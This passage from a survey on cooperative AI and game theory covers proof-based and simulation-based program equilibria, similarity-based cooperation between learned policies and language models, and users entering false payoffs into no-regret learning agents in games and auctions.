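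The result also covers programs that are not DupocBots. Critch proves that two programs with high enough limits on proof length will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Each program must allow longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. This requirement is much weaker than having the same text, but a program still does not benefit if its cooperation is too hard to prove. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage because it rewards principals for submitting code that others can analyse.

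### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot with the same high limit, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The programs are identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped, so they should do opposite things. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, which leaves only the conjectured outcome. But Critch and colleagues saw a gap in this argument, because both programs use the same proof checker, in which the two actions are not swapped. A proof about cooperation might therefore be shorter than the corresponding proof about defection.

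Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It adds to Peano Arithmetic one symbol for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which is which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. This settles the match:

1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Each statement becomes the other when cooperation and defection change places, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
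2. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false.
3. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

With the payoffs used earlier, DupocBot's principal gets 4 and CupodBot's gets 0, whatever limit on proof length the programs share. Both programs search for proofs of true statements, but the shortest proofs are always longer than the limit.

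Duclaux and colleagues also formalised the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and theorems, and AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months.

Machine checking is useful here because people easily get these matches wrong. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They state that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a high enough limit on its proof search, it defects against every program. If it defects, the statement it is trying to prove is true, because the "if" part is false. A proof that it will defect would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

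### Should a program exploit unconditional cooperators?

DupocBot earns 3 against a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They give the facetious example of a person with a cold who infects friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. The virus acts like an unconditional cooperator, and few people would feel they owed it anything.

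An alternative program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with its copies and with DupocBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

The second proof is harder than the first. To show that DupocBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must show that DupocBot's search fails. This requires ruling out a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic, since a contradiction would make every statement provable. As the example of 0 = 1 shows, a reliable system can't prove that it is free of contradictions. PrudentBot therefore runs its second check in a stronger system that assumes Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

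Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over to programs with limited proofs if the limits were chosen well, but this is uncertain for PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues study a version that makes both checks with the same limit *k*. When it plays DupocBot or its own copy, both programs cooperate if *k* symbols are enough to prove that a search of length *k* fails, and both defect if not. Logicians don't yet know whether *k* symbols are enough.

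Even PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues show that for any two programs of this kind that behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other.

### Cooperating because of a simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would act against it and copies that action. The chance of cooperating without a simulation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

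Suppose two of these "grounded" programs meet and ε = 0.1. The first has a 90% chance of simulating the second, which in the simulation has a 90% chance of simulating the first, and so on. The chance of reaching *n* nested simulations is 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the process stops with probability 1. On average it involves 1/ε = 10 program runs, including the first, and it reaches 100 nested simulations about once in 38,000 times. The innermost program cooperates and each program copies the one it simulates, so two grounded programs always cooperate.

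Now suppose the opponent submits some other program, which cooperates with probability *c*. It can't cooperate only when simulated, because it receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game. The grounded program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating gives 3 to the other player and defecting gives 1 to oneself, so the opponent expects

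3(ε + (1 − ε)c) + 1 − c = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

The opponent's payoff rises with *c* if ε is below 2/3, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. With ε = 0.1, for example, a constant cooperator earns 3 and a constant defector earns 1.3. At ε = 2/3, the opponent earns 3 whatever it does.

Unlike DupocBot, the grounded program is slightly exploitable. It earns only 0.9 against a constant defector because it cooperates a tenth of the time. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises its payoff to 0.99, but two grounded programs then need 100 runs on average instead of 10.

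Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation acts as the first round, and each program outside it responds to the move of the program it simulates, as if that move came from the previous round. Other strategies for repeated two-player games can become programs in the same way. With probability ε, the program plays the strategy's opening move. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and responds to the simulated move as the strategy would. In the Cournot game, for example, a firm's program could open with 1/8, then produce 1/8 if the simulated rival does and 1/2 if it doesn't. Two such programs each produce 1/8. Oesterheld proves that programs built this way inherit properties of the original strategies, so they can elicit the same responses in a game played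 once.

### Simulation with more than two players

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain why the method breaks down when each program has to simulate several others. Suppose there are three players and, with probability 0.9, each program simulates both of its opponents. Each program then starts 1.8 simulations on average, so they multiply. The probability *h* that the process ever stops is the smaller solution of

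h = 0.1 + 0.9h²,

which is 1/9. Eight times out of nine, the programs run forever.

Simulating one opponent at random avoids this. It is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, because a program that detects a defector can punish everyone by defecting. But sometimes a program must punish a specific player. In one of Cooper and colleagues' games, player 1 can only take money from player 2 and give it to player 3, or the reverse. If player 2 defects in a simulation run by player 1's program, the program can't determine whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

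One solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds. For example, if ε = 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, there are two earlier rounds. The program simulates the first by giving all the programs the sequence from 0.04 onwards, and the second by starting at 0.35. Simulated programs always have fewer earlier rounds than the program that runs them, so the process stops. Every program also has the whole history and can identify the first defector. However, the programs must save and reuse results, because repeating the same simulations makes the expected running time infinite when ε is small.

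Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players when the programs share random numbers. Simulation can then support all feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff, including payoffs that require correlated actions.

### Why simulation needs shared randomness

If each program has its own random numbers, a player can deviate some of the time and escape notice. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles the money to $6, and player 2 can keep it all or return $4. Suppose player 2's program is supposed to return $4 but keeps everything with probability *q*. If player 1's program simulates it once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair, player 2 expects

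(1 − q) × (2 + 4q).

At *q* = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 that player 2 gets by always being fair. Simulating more rounds may not help, because player 2's program can base its choice on a random number that stays the same in every round.

In this game, a different pair of programs supports the fair outcome. Player 2 submits a program that is always fair, and player 1's program simulates it twice with independent random numbers, sending the money only if it is fair both times. If player 2 instead submits a program that is unfair with probability *q*, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)² × (2 + 4q), which is never more than $2. Simulating twice doesn't cause endless recursion here because player 2's program runs no simulations.

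No such repair is possible in Cooper and colleagues' game of three pirates. Each pirate gets 10 gold pieces if all cooperate, but a pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but when one pirate has defected, neither of the others can secure this outcome alone.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other two pirates detects this in simulation at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other and of whether pirate 1 really defects. If they hire the lawyer whenever they detect defection, both do so only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 gets 9 when both hire the lawyer and otherwise averages 3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10 = 13. Its overall average is 10.75, so it gains by defecting. If the other pirates respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

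Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about one another only through simulation can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. The result excludes programs that punish others by never halting. With shared randomness, the other two can punish a deviator together. Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs don't need shared randomness because they always detect a changed text, even if the changed program rarely deviates. Simulation can therefore support fewer outcomes than text comparison when randomness is private.

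Private randomness is less of a problem when each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. It then matters how often each player punishes, but not whether they punish at the same time. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation can support every combination of payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets more than its minimax payoff.

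### Do differently designed programs cooperate?

Principals who choose different robust programs can still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares DupocBot, the grounded program, a modified PrudentBot, and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Any two of these programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium if ε is positive and at most 2/3.

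The proof that DupocBot and the grounded program cooperate again uses Löb's theorem. If there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, the grounded program certainly cooperates, because it either does so outright or copies DupocBot's action. So a proof that the grounded program cooperates would imply that it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because the statement it tries to prove follows directly from the grounded program's code.

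The grounded program cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε, and PrudentBot defects against programs that cooperate with constant defectors. The two therefore cooperate only if PrudentBot is modified to accept opponents that defect against a constant defector with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld also mostly sets aside limits on proof length, so the question that Duclaux and colleagues left open remains open for PrudentBot.

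The designs differ more when an opponent is only mostly cooperative. Against a program that cooperates 95% of the time, DupocBot defects because it cannot prove that the opponent will cooperate, so the opponent's average payoff is 0.05. A grounded program with ε = 0.1 cooperates 95.5% of the time, giving the same opponent an average of about 2.9. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks instead for a proof that the opponent cooperates with at least a chosen probability and, if it finds one, cooperates with that probability.

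### What proof and simulation cost

The simplest proof search tries every possible text in order, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols. Duclaux and colleagues consider such searches impractical, so they proved what the programs would do instead of running them.

A better proof search could be much faster. In reply to Oesterheld's argument that simulation is more efficient, Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots finish in a fraction of a second if both begin by checking the known proof that they cooperate. But a proof prepared in advance works only for opponents similar to the ones its author expected, and Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and the variety of programs that can cooperate.

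Simulation works even if nobody understands the opponent's code. Cooper and colleagues consider this an advantage when the opponent is a large neural network, about which proofs may be impossible. However, the grounded program has to run its opponent in full, so it takes little compute only if the opponent does. The opponent also has to halt. Against a program that runs forever, the grounded program never chooses an action unless it happens to cooperate without simulating, whereas DupocBot stops searching for a proof at its limit and defects.

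## How much must one policy know about another for cooperation to hold?

Policies can rarely read each other in full. Few firms publish the code that makes their decisions. For two neural networks to read each other's parameters, at least one must take in a network at least as large as itself, but networks are usually much larger than their inputs. One small network discussed below has 8,964 parameters and takes only 11 numbers as input.

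*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives each policy a single, possibly noisy number measuring how different the two policies are, instead of the other policy's text. A mediator whom both principals trust might calculate this number, or the policies might get a rougher measure by learning that they came from the same code base.

### Cooperating below a threshold

Suppose each principal in the Prisoner's Dilemma chooses only a threshold for its policy. Each policy receives a number equal to the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is drawn separately for each policy and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The policy cooperates if its number is at or below its threshold and defects otherwise.

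Thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4 are 1/4 apart. The policy with the lower threshold cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which happens with probability 1/4. The other cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2, which happens with probability 1/2. With the payoffs used earlier, the principal with the lower threshold averages 3 × 1/2 + 3/4 = 2.25, and the other averages 3 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.25. But the better-off principal could gain by raising its threshold to 3/4. Both policies would then cooperate three-quarters of the time, and each principal would average 2.5.

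If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each principal gets 3. Suppose one principal lowers its threshold by *d*, where *d* is at most 1/2. Its own policy now cooperates with probability 1 − 2*d*, because it has a lower threshold and also sees a higher number. The other policy only sees a higher number, so it cooperates with probability 1 − *d*. The deviating principal expects

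3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d.

A policy that lowers its threshold slightly below 1 defects more often, but it loses more from the other policy's response than it gains from defecting. Larger cuts are even worse. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help either, because it also makes the policies more different.

Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but only because cooperating benefits the other player enough. If the benefit were 1.5 instead of 3, a player who lowered their threshold by *d* would gain 2*d* and lose only 1.5*d*. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that the benefit must be at least twice what a player gains by defecting.

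With a benefit of 3, any common threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, as is mutual defection, but both principals do best at 1. If they fail to coordinate, they lose less than with exact-copy programs. Thresholds of 1 and 3/4 give the principals 1.75 and 2.75, while two exact-copy programs with different texts give each principal only 1.

More noise doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation. If the noise is ten times larger, thresholds ten times higher produce the same behaviour. But if the noise has no upper limit, a policy can cooperate with certainty only by ignoring the number, which gives the other player a reason to defect. For example, suppose the noise follows a normal distribution and cooperating gives the other player 2. The principals must then choose the same threshold, no higher than the peak of the distribution, so their policies cooperate at most half the time.

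In Bagwell's example, a follower could dismiss a surprising signal as an error. Here the principals fix their policies before the signal arrives, so the policies respond even to an unexpected one.

A principal could also try to fake similarity. Suppose both principals always try to make the other's policy receive a difference of 0 as input, and each attempt succeeds with probability *m*. Against a policy with a threshold of 1, a principal who submits "always defect" expects a payoff of 1 + 3*m*, compared with 3 for submitting the same threshold policy. Full cooperation therefore remains an equilibrium if *m* is at most 2/3.

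### Two values can be enough

A signal with only two possible values can support as wide a range of outcomes as full access to the other policy. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves this folk theorem by adapting Tennenholtz's construction, in which each program checks whether the other is an exact copy of itself, so that the comparison happens outside the programs. The signal is 0 if both principals submit exactly the agreed policies, and 1 otherwise. Each agreed policy plays its part of the chosen outcome when it sees 0 and punishes the other principal when it sees 1. The policies need only this one bit, but whatever produces the signal must be able to check both policies against the agreement.

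The signal in this construction can differ from any ordinary measure of similarity. In one of the earlier program equilibria, principal 1 always cooperates and principal 2 cooperates only 40% of the time, for payoffs of 1.2 and 3.6. To support this outcome, the signal shows no difference between two policies that behave differently, but shows a difference between two copies of either one.

### Why similarity favours equal payoffs

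More natural measures of difference rule out such lopsided agreements. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves this for symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorem makes three assumptions about the signal:

- It treats the two principals alike.
- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than that policy's own copy does.
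- Whatever strategy a principal wants to play, it can find a policy that plays something arbitrarily close to it while looking about as different from the other policy as possible.

Under these conditions, if no other equilibrium is a Pareto improvement on a given equilibrium, both principals get the same payoff in it.

A principal who gets less can copy the other's policy. In the lopsided agreement, principal 1 could submit principal 2's policy. The two copies would look at least as similar as the original pair, so both would cooperate at least 40% of the time. Principal 1 would then average at least 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 = 1.8 instead of 1.2, so the original agreement can't be an equilibrium.

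Programs that read each other's code can support many different divisions of the gains, and the principals may disagree about which they want. If the programs instead respond to a suitable measure of their similarity, the principals agree on which equilibrium is best, which makes choosing one easier. They may still fail to reach it, because mutual defection remains possible.

The theorem can fail if the game isn't additive. In one counterexample, players who cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma must also play a version of Chicken. Similarity can get them to cooperate, but it doesn't determine which of them swerves.

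Unequal information can also produce unequal payoffs. Suppose principal 1's policy always recognises a copy of itself, but principal 2's policy fails to do so 10% of the time and defects when it fails. Principal 2 then averages 3.1 and principal 1 averages 2.7, so the principal whose policy has worse information does better. Principal 1 can't gain by submitting a different policy, because principal 2's policy would detect the change and always defect.

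### Can learning agents find these equilibria?

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020), an early study of learning in this setting, gave the agents more information about each other by letting each one predict how its opponent would play against it. The policies had the same form as Oesterheld's grounded program. Each agent learned how often to use a prediction, how often to cooperate without one, and how often to cooperate after predicting cooperation or defection. Each agent had to act without a prediction at least once in 1,000 times on average, which kept the agents from predicting each other forever.

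The agents played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs ten times those used here, and adjusted their policies after each game. Simple learners, which treated the opponent's policy as fixed, learned to defect even when they started close to the grounded program. Against an opponent that usually rewards cooperation, cooperating unconditionally earns slightly more than punishing defection, because it avoids chains of retaliation. But as one agent stops punishing defection, the other has less reason to cooperate.

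Hutter also tested learners that anticipate how their own changes will affect the opponent's next update. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of these learners averaged about 29, close to the 30 that mutual cooperation yields.

In Chicken, learners that anticipated their opponent's updates did little better than simple learners. When two simple learners played, one always swerved and the other always went straight, for an average payoff of 20. When two anticipating learners played, one that assumed larger updates could push the other into swerving, averaging 33 while its opponent got about 10. When both principals chose the learner that assumed larger updates, each averaged only about 21. With some approximate versions, both agents went straight every time, because each calculated as if the other would give way.

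*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reports experiments with neural networks whose only information about each other is a difference score. The score is the average distance between the networks' outputs on a set of test inputs, plus noise. The networks play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each action is a function that turns ten numbers into three. One function counts as full cooperation and another as defection, and payoffs depend on how close each network's output is to these functions. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives each −5.

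The networks took turns learning to respond to each other. In all 26 runs from random starting points, at least one network ended with a payoff below −5, and the average payoff was −5.26. Cooperating with similar policies benefits a network only if the other policy already does the same, and random networks almost never start out that way.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated networks, which in this game means cooperating with the copy and defecting against the random networks. In every run, this training produced policies that cooperated when the score was low and moved towards defection as it rose. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs ended in partly cooperative equilibria. The average payoff across all 28 was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by 0.04 on average,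 in line with the theorem about equal payoffs.

To check whether the successful runs had reached equilibria, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each network. In all but one of these runs, none of the changes improved a network's payoff.

The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training, but quickly lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. Random networks may also be poor substitutes for real opponents. A policy that has only learned to tell copies from random networks might cooperate with any trained opponent that is similar enough to it, even one that defects. Learners that anticipate each other's updates sometimes found cooperative policies without the initial training, but much less reliably.

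### Where the number comes from

These experiments assume that someone can supply a suitable difference score. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tried to construct similarity scores for language models. In their first experiment, they told each of nine models a score between 0% and 100% before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six behaved much like threshold policies, always defecting at 0% and switching to full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%.

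They then scored pairs of models by how often their answers matched on existing tests. Scores from moral questions led to mostly cooperative play, while scores from a difficult test of expert knowledge led to almost universal defection. However, some models cooperated even when told that a high score came from comparing random coin tosses.

The models often treated the score as the probability that the other model would make the same choice. With the payoffs used here, a player who believes the other will copy a switch to defection with probability *b* expects 4 − 3*b* from defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if *b* is above 1/3. Principals in the similarity meta-game don't need this belief. Either can change its policy alone, but doing so affects the score, which is why cooperation holds.

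Scores from unrelated tests don't provide this incentive, because a principal could instruct its model to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma without changing its answers to science questions.

### How transparency changes cooperation

In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, a transparency map gives each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program on the menu. For example, if principal 2 submits DupocBot, principal 1's program might receive a belief of 85% on DupocBot and 15% on a constant defector.

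The program determines whether it would cooperate with each possible opponent. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen *caution level*. In this example, DupocBot cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 but defects at 0.9. It loses its guarantee against exploitation, because it would also cooperate with a defector that produced the same belief.

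The experiments use eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, on average. If all eight programs are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At a transparency level of 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, which is roughly the uncertainty between three equally likely programs.

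The researchers looked for equilibria at each level and also simulated *replicator dynamics*, in which programs become more common when they earn more than the population average. With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation from random starting mixtures, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. DupocBot, which no program on the menu can exploit, survived in all 1,000 populations.

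With partial transparency, cooperation appears abruptly as transparency increases. When the caution level is 0.8 and the information is about how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency level of 0.47 results in mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it.

The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium. The beliefs give more weight to programs similar to the one submitted. One set of experiments measures similarity by the programs' actions against the eight possible opponents, and the other by the structure of their code.

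| Caution level | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency because they must be surer that their opponent is one they would cooperate with. At a caution level of 1 they need certainty, which these maps provide only when they identify the opponent exactly. When programs are less cautious, information about similarity of code supports cooperation at lower transparency levels than information about similarity of behaviour, but the order reverses at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9.

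Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above the levels in the table. Below those levels, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, but in a few narrow ranges of behavioural transparency they cycled among four programs, with both sides cooperating about 20% of the time.

These thresholds depend on the menu of programs and on the unsolved question about proof length that also affects PrudentBot. The table assumes that *k* symbols are not enough to prove that a search of length *k* fails. If they are enough, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear as transparency increases, and return as it increases further.

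## Should a user tell a learning agent the truth about the user's payoffs?

When play is repeated, delegates can respond to each other's past actions without access to code or similarity scores. A learning agent does this by playing an action more often if it would have done well in earlier rounds. Its user, who is the principal here, tells it which payoffs to maximise. Kolumbus and Nisan find that in many games a user does better by entering false payoffs than true ones.

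### What learning agents converge to

An agent's *regret* compares what it earned with what the best single action would have earned. After *T* rounds, it is

max over fixed actions *a* of (total payoff from always playing *a* against the opponents' actual moves) − (total payoff earned).

Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of matching pennies as the player who wins when the coins match, and its opponent shows heads 60 times. Always showing heads would have earned 60 − 40 = 20. If the agent earned 4, its regret, the shortfall from the best single action, is 16, or 0.16 per round. A *no-regret algorithm* makes regret per round approach zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponents do. *Multiplicative weights*, a common example, chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by a factor that increases with what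 that action would have earned.

Regret treats the opponents' moves as fixed, although the opponents might have moved differently if the agent had. A no-regret agent therefore never cooperates to encourage later cooperation, and never punishes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting would have earned 1 more in every round where the agent cooperated, so the agent learns to defect.

When every agent uses a no-regret algorithm, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are probability distributions over combinations of actions under which no player would do better on average by switching in advance to one fixed action while the others carried on as before.

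*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with two bidders who each value an item at 1. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. In each round both bidders make the same bid, which is equally likely to be 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73. Each bidder averages about 0.271, and no fixed bid would earn more than 0.27, so neither has any regret. But a bidder who knew that both were due to bid 0 would bid 0.01 instead and win for certain. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium, in which a player has no reason to deviate even after learning its assigned bid.

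Kolumbus and Nisan show that for every coarse correlated equilibrium of a game, there are no-regret algorithms that converge to it. If a game has more than one, other no-regret algorithms alternate between them forever, in longer and longer phases. They therefore restrict most of their theorems to games with only one coarse correlated equilibrium, which is also the only Nash equilibrium. In these games, the average play of any no-regret agents approaches that equilibrium, even if their round-to-round behaviour never converges.

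### Gaining from a false report

The meta-game between users has three steps:

1. Each user enters payoffs into its agent, which may differ from the user's true payoffs.
2. The agents play the base game many times, each learning to maximise the payoffs its user entered.
3. Each user receives the average of its true payoffs from the actions the agents took.

Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game *manipulation-free* if it is a Nash equilibrium for all users to enter the truth. One of their examples is a game where the row player has these true payoffs:

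| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 4 |

If the row player chooses Top, the column player gets 3 from Left and 4 from Right. If the row player chooses Bottom, the column player gets 1 more from Left than from Right. Bottom strictly dominates Top for the row player, so if both users enter their true payoffs, the row agent learns to play Bottom. The column agent then learns to play Left, and the row user gets 2.

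Now suppose the row user enters 5 instead of 1 for Top and Left. The row agent now does better with Top against Left, but still does better with Bottom against Right. The column agent prefers Right against Top and Left against Bottom, so no pair of fixed actions is stable. In the only equilibrium of the game with these entries, the row agent plays Top half the time, which makes the column agent indifferent. The column agent plays Left with the probability *q* that makes the row agent indifferent:

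5q + 3(1 − q) = 2q + 4(1 − q),

so *q* = 1/4. At the row user's true payoffs, Top then averages 2.5 and Bottom averages 3.5. Since the agent plays each half the time, the user gets 3 instead of 2. An entry of *c* above 2 makes the column agent play Left with probability 1/(*c* − 1) and gives the row user 3.5 − 2/(*c* − 1). Entering 101 yields 3.48, and higher entries approach 3.5.

This game is Conitzer's example of commitment to a mixed strategy, with 1 added to each of the row player's payoffs. Conitzer's leader could approach 2.5 by committing to a suitable lottery, and the row user here approaches the equivalent 3.5 without announcing anything. Learning also resolves the tie that made Conitzer's best commitment unstable. If the column agent started playing Left too often, the row agent would play Top more, which would make Right the better response again.

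The column user can manipulate its agent too, by entering almost 4 instead of 3 for Left against Top. The column agent then loses very little by playing Left against Top, so it is indifferent between Left and Right only if the row agent plays Top nearly all the time (10/11 of the time for an entry of 3.9). As both users make their entries more extreme, play approaches Top and Right, with payoffs of 3 and 4. There is no exact equilibrium, because a slightly more extreme entry can always help, but the possible gain shrinks toward zero. Both users do better than if both had entered the truth.

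Kolumbus and Nisan study two-player games in which one user has a dominant strategy. They prove that this user gains by misreporting if their Stackelberg outcome as leader differs from the Nash equilibrium and users can change enough of the payoffs they enter. The user can enter payoffs that make the Stackelberg leader's action dominant, so that their agent learns to play it and the other agent learns the best response. In the example, the row user gets 3 by making Top dominant. The column user can't gain by misreporting if the row user is truthful, because the row agent then learns to play Bottom whatever the column agent does.

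### Reporting a false cost

In the Cournot game, both users enter a cost of 2/5 instead of the true 1/2 and each earns 1/50, as with the managers' sales bonuses. Entering a cost has the same effect as an incentive contract because the delegate acts on the cost it is given while the principal pays the real one.

The rival manager had to see the contract. The rival agent learns to cut production by observing how much the other firm produces, so it doesn't have to see the payoffs that firm reported to its own agent.

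If the firms' costs differ enough, the lower-cost firm can drive the other out of the market. Suppose firm 1's unit cost is 0.35 and firm 2's is 0.6. If both enter their true costs, they produce 0.3 and 0.05, and firm 1 earns 0.09. In an equilibrium of the meta-game, firm 1 enters a cost of 0.2, its agent produces 0.4, and the price falls from 0.65 to 0.6. Firm 2 can no longer make a profit and produces nothing. Firm 1 now earns more, 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.35) = 0.1, and its customers pay less.

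### When misreporting cancels out

In another example from Kolumbus and Nisan, a variant of matching pennies, both users can gain by misreporting alone, but in equilibrium neither does better than with the truth:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

The row user can enter any value in place of its 2, and the column user any value in place of its 3. In this game's only equilibrium, each agent's mixture makes the other indifferent. The row user's entry therefore determines how often the column agent plays Left, and the column user's entry determines how often the row agent plays Top.

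| Row's entry | Column's entry | Chance of Top | Chance of Left | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 3 (true) | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/5, 1/3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/5, 2/5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1/5, 1/3 |

If both users enter 1, both do better than with the truth, but each could gain by entering an even lower number. Only the last pair of entries is an equilibrium. When the row agent plays Top 2/5 of the time, the row user averages 1/5 whatever the column agent does, so the row user can't gain by influencing the column agent. Likewise, the column user can't gain by influencing the row agent when the column agent plays Left 1/3 of the time. In this equilibrium, each user gets their minimax payoff, the same as when both tell the truth.

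Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in every two-by-two game where one player does better on one diagonal of the table and the other player does better on the other diagonal, payoffs return to what they would be if both users told the truth. However, telling the truth is an equilibrium only if the players' equilibrium mixtures stay the same when the players swap roles, as in ordinary matching pennies.

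### Auctions between learning agents

Online advertising already uses this kind of delegation. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes how advertisers give a bidding system a broad goal and some constraints instead of setting a bid for each group of keywords. Kolumbus and Nisan cite data from large ad auctions in which bids are largely consistent with no-regret learning.

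In a *second-price* auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price the winner pays, so people bidding for themselves can do no better than bid their true values. Kolumbus and Nisan show that this no longer holds when users report their values to agents that learn by multiplicative weights.

Suppose one user reports a value of 1 and the other 0.5, and neither agent bids above its user's reported value. The first agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. From then on, the second agent loses whatever it bids, so it does not learn to stop making low bids. Its bids remain spread between 0 and 0.5, and the winner pays about 0.27 on average.

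A truthful user whose value is 0.4 would therefore always lose to a rival reporting 0.5. By reporting 1 instead, the user wins nearly every auction at an average price of about 0.27, gaining about 0.13 each time. The higher bidder does best by reporting as high a value as possible, but many reports are equally good for the losing bidder. The meta-game so has many equilibria, and Kolumbus and Nisan find no natural way to predict which one users will reach or how much the auctioneer will earn.

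In a *first-price* auction, where winners pay their own bids, people bidding for themselves have a reason to bid less than their true values. But when learning agents bid for them, users do best by reporting their true values to the agents. This result covers *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely choose actions that have done clearly worse than others so far. If two such agents converge, the one with the higher reported value wins and pays roughly the lower reported value. Their users therefore effectively face a second-price auction, in which truthful reporting is best. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that the result holds for multiplicative weights without assuming convergence.

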